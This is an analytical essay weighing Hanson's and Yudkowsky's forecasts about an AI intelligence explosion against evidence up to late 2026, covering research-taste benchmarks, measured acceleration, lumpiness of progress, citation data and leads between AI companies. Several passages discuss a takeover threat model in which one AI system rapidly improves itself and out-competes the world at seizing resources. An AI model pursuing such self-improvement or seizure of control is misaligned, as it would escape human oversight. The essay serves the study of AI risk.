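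Choosing experiments well is a different skill from carrying them out, and matters more when computing power is scarce. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a test of this skill in which the AI under evaluation designs experiments for eight open-ended research problems and interprets the results, while the same separate coding agent always does the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts by 24 human experts with 2.3 times less computation (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with more than $9,100 for an expert, according to WATTBA's *AI-model ontwerpt experimenten beter dan 24 ervaren AI-onderzoekers* (2026).

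This is a large change from 2024. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared the agents of that time with 61 experts on seven research tasks. The agents did better than the experts when both had two hours, but worse when both had eight.

TasteVal also bears directly on the dispute over computing power, because an AI that needs half the experiments has in effect doubled the chips available for them. Sherburn found that this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months. These findings can both be true if scores flatten out late in an attempt, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the old score much sooner. The three-month figure therefore makes the recent change look larger than the final scores do.

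TasteVal always supplies the problem, and AI models do worse when they have to judge which problems deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for random guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature as of 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Published papers are an imperfect standard, because a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. People at OpenAI still decide for themselves which problems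 deserve attention.

### Has progress sped up, and did AI cause it?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. One candidate was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, as efficiency does in the model when r is above 1. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one two to three times steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the result does not rule out a runaway. The three measures that sped up all lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

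A later acceleration at Anthropic is harder to interpret. METR estimated that the company's scores on an index of overall capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation, that perhaps Anthropic was just late in adopting the same training methods as OpenAI. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once. If agents had added a second doubling, one might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its old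 pace, and it is not. This is a good reason not to credit the agents by default, although one speed-up per company is very little data.

Nostalgebraist's explanation cannot account for OpenAI's pretraining loss, because the loss does not measure the training that produces reasoning models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The lines show loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

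The sudden drop also has a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model finished around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. A company that fixes its problems, applies two years of ordinary human ideas at once and has plenty of spare computing power would produce such a drop.

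The timing supports gw's explanation for the start of the drop. OpenAI's researchers used agents only modestly at the beginning of 2026, and the agents' working hours did not overtake theirs until June. Agents are therefore very unlikely to have done most of the work on a model finished by March. They could have contributed much more to the autumn models, but the published losses do not separate their contribution from that of the additional computing power.

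The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later progress look faster. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artefact.

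Broader indices of ability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. That might be why a model much better at predicting text has not improved as much on these indices, though METR presents it only as a hypothesis.

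### Why the absence of a runaway is weak evidence

By the end of 2026, no AI had improved itself in a loop that outpaced people. Both Hanson and someone who believed that r was 2 would expect this. As long as people do an essential fifth of the research at their old speed, research overall can go at most five times faster, however good the agents become at the rest. The model's doubling times start to shrink only when the last slow tasks speed up too. Until then, a world heading for an explosion can look very similar to one improving gradually, since AI is an increasingly useful research tool in both.

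The accelerations of 2024 to 2026 are weak evidence against Hanson, because a new training method or a backlog of human ideas can double the rate of progress once without making the next doubling come sooner.

The two views' predictions will differ more clearly if AI takes over choosing problems and judging results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would work under human supervision. According to WATTBA, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said after TasteVal that he now thought it more likely that an AI would be able to develop its own stronger successor in 2027. If that happens and computing power stays roughly constant, equal-sized improvements should arrive at shrinking intervals if r is above 1 and at growing intervals if it is below 1.

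## Whether one AI project would leave the rest behind

Hanson's third claim is that no single system would get far enough ahead to take control. An AI that doubles its own abilities every month won't take control if a dozen rivals are doing the same. The dispute is largely about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If most of the value comes from small advances, which many teams make and soon copy, the leading team never has much that the others lack. But a team that found one enormous advance might jump far ahead.

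Hanson's evidence comes mostly from the history of technology. In AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave the example of locomotives. A graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 shows some jumps, but even the biggest are a small fraction of the total improvement. Large ideas also take effect gradually, because the small ideas that support them take time to arrive.

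### The super-villain plot

Hanson described the feared scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future economy run by emulated human brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reprints the passage. In this scenario, a small team with one AI and tiny resources by world standards finds a big innovation in architecture, the overall design of an AI system. This helps the team and its AI find several related innovations. Together, these innovations make the AI better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at improving itself, even though everyone else is also innovating and guarding against theft. Within days to months, the AI controls more than the rest of the world economy.

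Hanson wrote that the idea of one AI project leaving the rest behind looks suspiciously like a comic-book plot about a super-villain in a secret laboratory. The team would have to find the innovations before anyone else and keep them secret for long enough. His fifteen reasons for doubt included that architecture had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

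Most of the fifteen get a single clause. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites don't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser, who considers Hanson among the best-informed critics of the scenario, agreed. The list is also a better argument against a lone genius pulling away than against a large company doing so, because a company that already has the best model and billions of dollars' worth of chips needs a much smaller advance.

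### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as evidence for his side. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and produced a stronger player. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge and components from many specialised companies were supposed to stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead, but DeepMind had needed neither. In about two years, and without recursive self-improvement, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them.

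Hanson answered that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, he added that one unusually large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how large earthquakes tend to be, and that the same is true of one large gain in AI. He wrote that two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

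But a single event can matter a lot if the two sides gave it very different chances. If such a leap had a 50 per cent chance within a decade on Yudkowsky's view and 10 per cent on Hanson's, seeing one should multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by five. Hanson's reply works only if he had expected leaps of this size fairly often. He told AI Impacts that he had, and that AlphaGo was a lump but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

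Some of the leap may also have come from hardware. DeepMind soon applied the same method to chess and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the user gjm estimated very roughly that DeepMind's program had 5,000 times as much processing power, and that Stockfish might have improved about as much with the same advantage.

The best candidate for a second big lump is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post, judged that it had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. But GPT-3 came from a different company than the first lump, and OpenAI built it mostly by enlarging an existing design. Other companies caught up with both DeepMind and OpenAI. One project would leave the rest behind only if the team that found one lump were much more likely than its rivals to find the next.

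### Counting citations

In the same 2018 post, Hanson proposed a test that he thought people could run on existing data. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is lumpier than in other fields, its citations should be spread more unequally across papers. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.

The test relies on *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year and found that the results followed nearly the same lognormal curve in every field examined. This means that the logarithm of citations had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and its variance was about 1.3. If the distribution were exactly lognormal with that variance, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers would receive about 12 per cent of all citations,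 and the top 10 per cent would receive about 44 per cent. The other 90 per cent would receive more than half, which fits Hanson's picture of innovation.

Nobody appears to have run the test as Hanson described it. The nearest attempt is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 7.2 million computer science papers. It measured the concentration of citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper gets nearly all of them. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If citations followed a lognormal curve, the share going to the top 1 per cent of papers would have risen from about 13 to about 19 per cent.

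Hanson did not expect citations to become more concentrated, but this finding does not meet his test. Lu and colleagues measured computer science as a whole and did not compare its citations with those of other fields. They also counted the citations that papers of all ages received each year, so a few old classics could account for the rise. Researchers were crowding into AI at the same time, and a fashion can concentrate citations without any large advance.

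Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, compared fields using preprints, which researchers post before formal publication. They matched each category of preprints with similar journals and found that citations were more unequal among the preprints in every category. Computer science citations were concentrated even without famous outliers such as the transformer paper, but the gap between preprints and journals was largest in condensed matter physics. Well-known authors gained disproportionately from preprints, which suggests that citations partly measure fame.

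The regularity is also weaker than Hanson supposed. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) found that many fields have similar curves but quite a few don't, so an unusual result for machine learning would be less striking. A normal result might not mean much either. Hanson acknowledged in a later note that citations might depend only on a paper's rank within its field, in which case the best paper of the year would get the same share whether it was slightly or vastly better than the next. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

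Even a perfect version would measure only published advances, which every rival can read. The feared scenario depends on an advance that one team keeps secret. It might also depend on a threshold, as a reader of Hanson's post argued, citing the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements each added nothing to the yield, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

### What Hanson expected in 2022

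In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson returned to the argument and vocabulary of the betterness post, writing that his opponents assumed "a lumpy conceptual essence to 'betterness'" that he found implausible. He argued that change is often lumpy within a narrow technology, but the lumps average out over a wider area, and mental tasks are a wider area than energy or transport.

Averaging across skills smooths progress if the lumps in each skill are independent. With 100 independent skills of equal weight, fluctuations in the average are a tenth as large as in a single skill, because 1/√100 = 0.1. If one advance raises all 100 skills together, averaging does not smooth the jump. Better pretraining is an advance of this kind, so breadth alone does not guarantee smooth progress.

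Hanson also wrote that if AI developed like earlier technologies, many competing suppliers would sell systems of similar ability at similar prices. Late 2026 fits this only in part, because buyers have a choice of suppliers but neither abilities nor prices are very similar. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable scored 65 on the tester's index, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 and Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

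Hanson expected abilities to rise gradually. Companies have released many intermediate models. Foom would require a system to appear suddenly, and none has. But the gains have been steep. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

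Abilities were also not expected to grow faster than customers could usefully apply them, but this looks doubtful. Demand has grown very quickly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put output per hour in nonfarm businesses only 2.1 per cent above the year before, at the low end of its recent range. That figure covers the whole economy and would be slow to reflect any new technology, but it is little evidence that customers are keeping up.

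Hanson was most clearly wrong about specialisation. He expected AI systems to be about as specialised as human workers, with companies distinguishing themselves by the tasks their systems did. Instead, the leading companies sell general models that compete for mostly the same work. Chandra and colleagues found in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) that GPT-6 Astra correctly completed 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Few people could match that result or the model's FrontierMath score, and the same model also writes software.

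### Scoring the 2008 debate

The most thorough comparison of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts is 1a3orn's LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). 1a3orn went through the collected debate, chose disputes on which strong evidence had since appeared, and asked whose view would have left someone who held it more surprised by that evidence.

Yudkowsky won the argument over Cyc, a database of facts and rules that programmers had entered by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, while Yudkowsky had given it almost no chance. Yudkowsky also won, more narrowly, on whether AI would come before brain emulations. Hanson had thought emulations slightly more likely to come first, but both men had been very unsure. Both verdicts for Yudkowsky look more secure in 2026, because models that learned from ordinary text prove theorems without Cyc and nobody has emulated a human brain.

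Hanson's prediction about sharing between AIs proved more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that AIs could hardly exchange what they learned, and improvements to one would mostly not help the others. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. 1a3orn found that nearly everyone now used transformers, that an improvement to them helped with speech, images and text, and that developers could sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters.

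Several commenters disputed this claim. Averaging generally requires models that shared the early part of their training, but companies mostly train new models from scratch. One reader doubted that anyone could easily transfer knowledge between two models that had learned different facts.

Yudkowsky may therefore have been right about direct exchange. But rivals can catch up without it by reading published research, training a model on another model's answers, or starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Record reported in November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the US companies adopting Chinese open-weight models. This spread of models is much closer to what Hanson expected.

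Hanson was also right about computing power, the last of the clear predictions. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. 1a3orn answered that the computing power behind machine learning had doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, which multiplied it by about 65,000. Some commenters thought researchers could have got far on 2008 hardware with today's algorithms. But AI companies are not relying on better algorithms alone. Anthropic by itself has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune.

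This prediction improves Hanson's track record more than it supports his conclusion. If progress depends on computing power, one person working alone can't take over the world, but few companies can afford to compete. A rival needs years and a great deal of money to match a leader's data centres, even though ideas can spread in a day.

Other disputes were harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge, but GPT-4 learned from a large share of what people have written. 1a3orn thought progress came from many small improvements, as Hanson had said, while a commenter thought GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in computing power. Since 2023, reinforcement learning has given practice a larger role again, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view on human knowledge.

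1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better than Yudkowsky overall, though giving a lot of weight to Hanson's admiration for Cyc could make them even. One commenter thought this was too kind to Hanson, because that admiration implied that a single general method like deep learning shouldn't work at all. A later reviewer remarked that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue over how to score it after the events.

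### How far ahead the leaders are

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis held that any method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithms need only 2^o(n) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n.

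OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) dates an internal Claude model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, so the model can't have taken it from OpenAI's announcement. Two rival companies evidently had models capable of the same major discovery at about the same time. Researchers elsewhere posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

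One theorem is a small sample, and it stands out because both companies proved it. Earlier that month, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, all produced by an unreleased model. A fair comparison would test every company's best internal model on the same problems.

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can use, so they can't measure how far the leading AI projects are ahead of the rest. That gap may be growing unseen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

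The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading public models by some months. That lag could lengthen under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, which requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres.

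How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. If ability doubles every T months and a rival is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). A three-month lead puts it ahead by a factor of about 1.2 when ability doubles once a year, but by a factor of 8 when it doubles every month. If self-improvement speeds up, companies could therefore grow far apart in ability even if they stay only a few months apart. To prevent this, the rival would have to shorten its lag, which it could do only if it kept getting access to the leader's advances and enough computing power to use them.

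The record to the end of 2026 favours Hanson's view that no single AI project would leave the rest behind, but it doesn't rule out two or three companies doing so.

### Hanson's timelines

Hanson also made much bolder forecasts about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had earlier reached a similar figure from AI researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come.

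Lumpiness also affects this forecast. If human-level AI needed one big discovery that could come at any time, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance would be about 1 in 200 each year, including the next. If it needed thousands of small steps with the same average total, it would almost certainly take close to 200 years. But needing many small steps implies a late date only if most of them are still to come, and Hanson's guess about how many remain was separate from his argument about lumpiness.

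He also told AI Impacts that the boom of the time did not look very different from earlier ones, when people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations. That judgement has held up poorly. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled conjectures that had been open for decades. They still can't do most people's jobs, which is Hanson's preferred measure, but a wait of another century for that looks far too long.

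Hanson could be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive and still be right that one project won't leave the rest behind. Several companies could reach it in the same year, or one could reach it alone after three centuries of slow progress. The speed of progress counts more against his claim in the same interview that intelligence consists of many tools of limited scope, because he expected that people would have to build those tools piece by piece.
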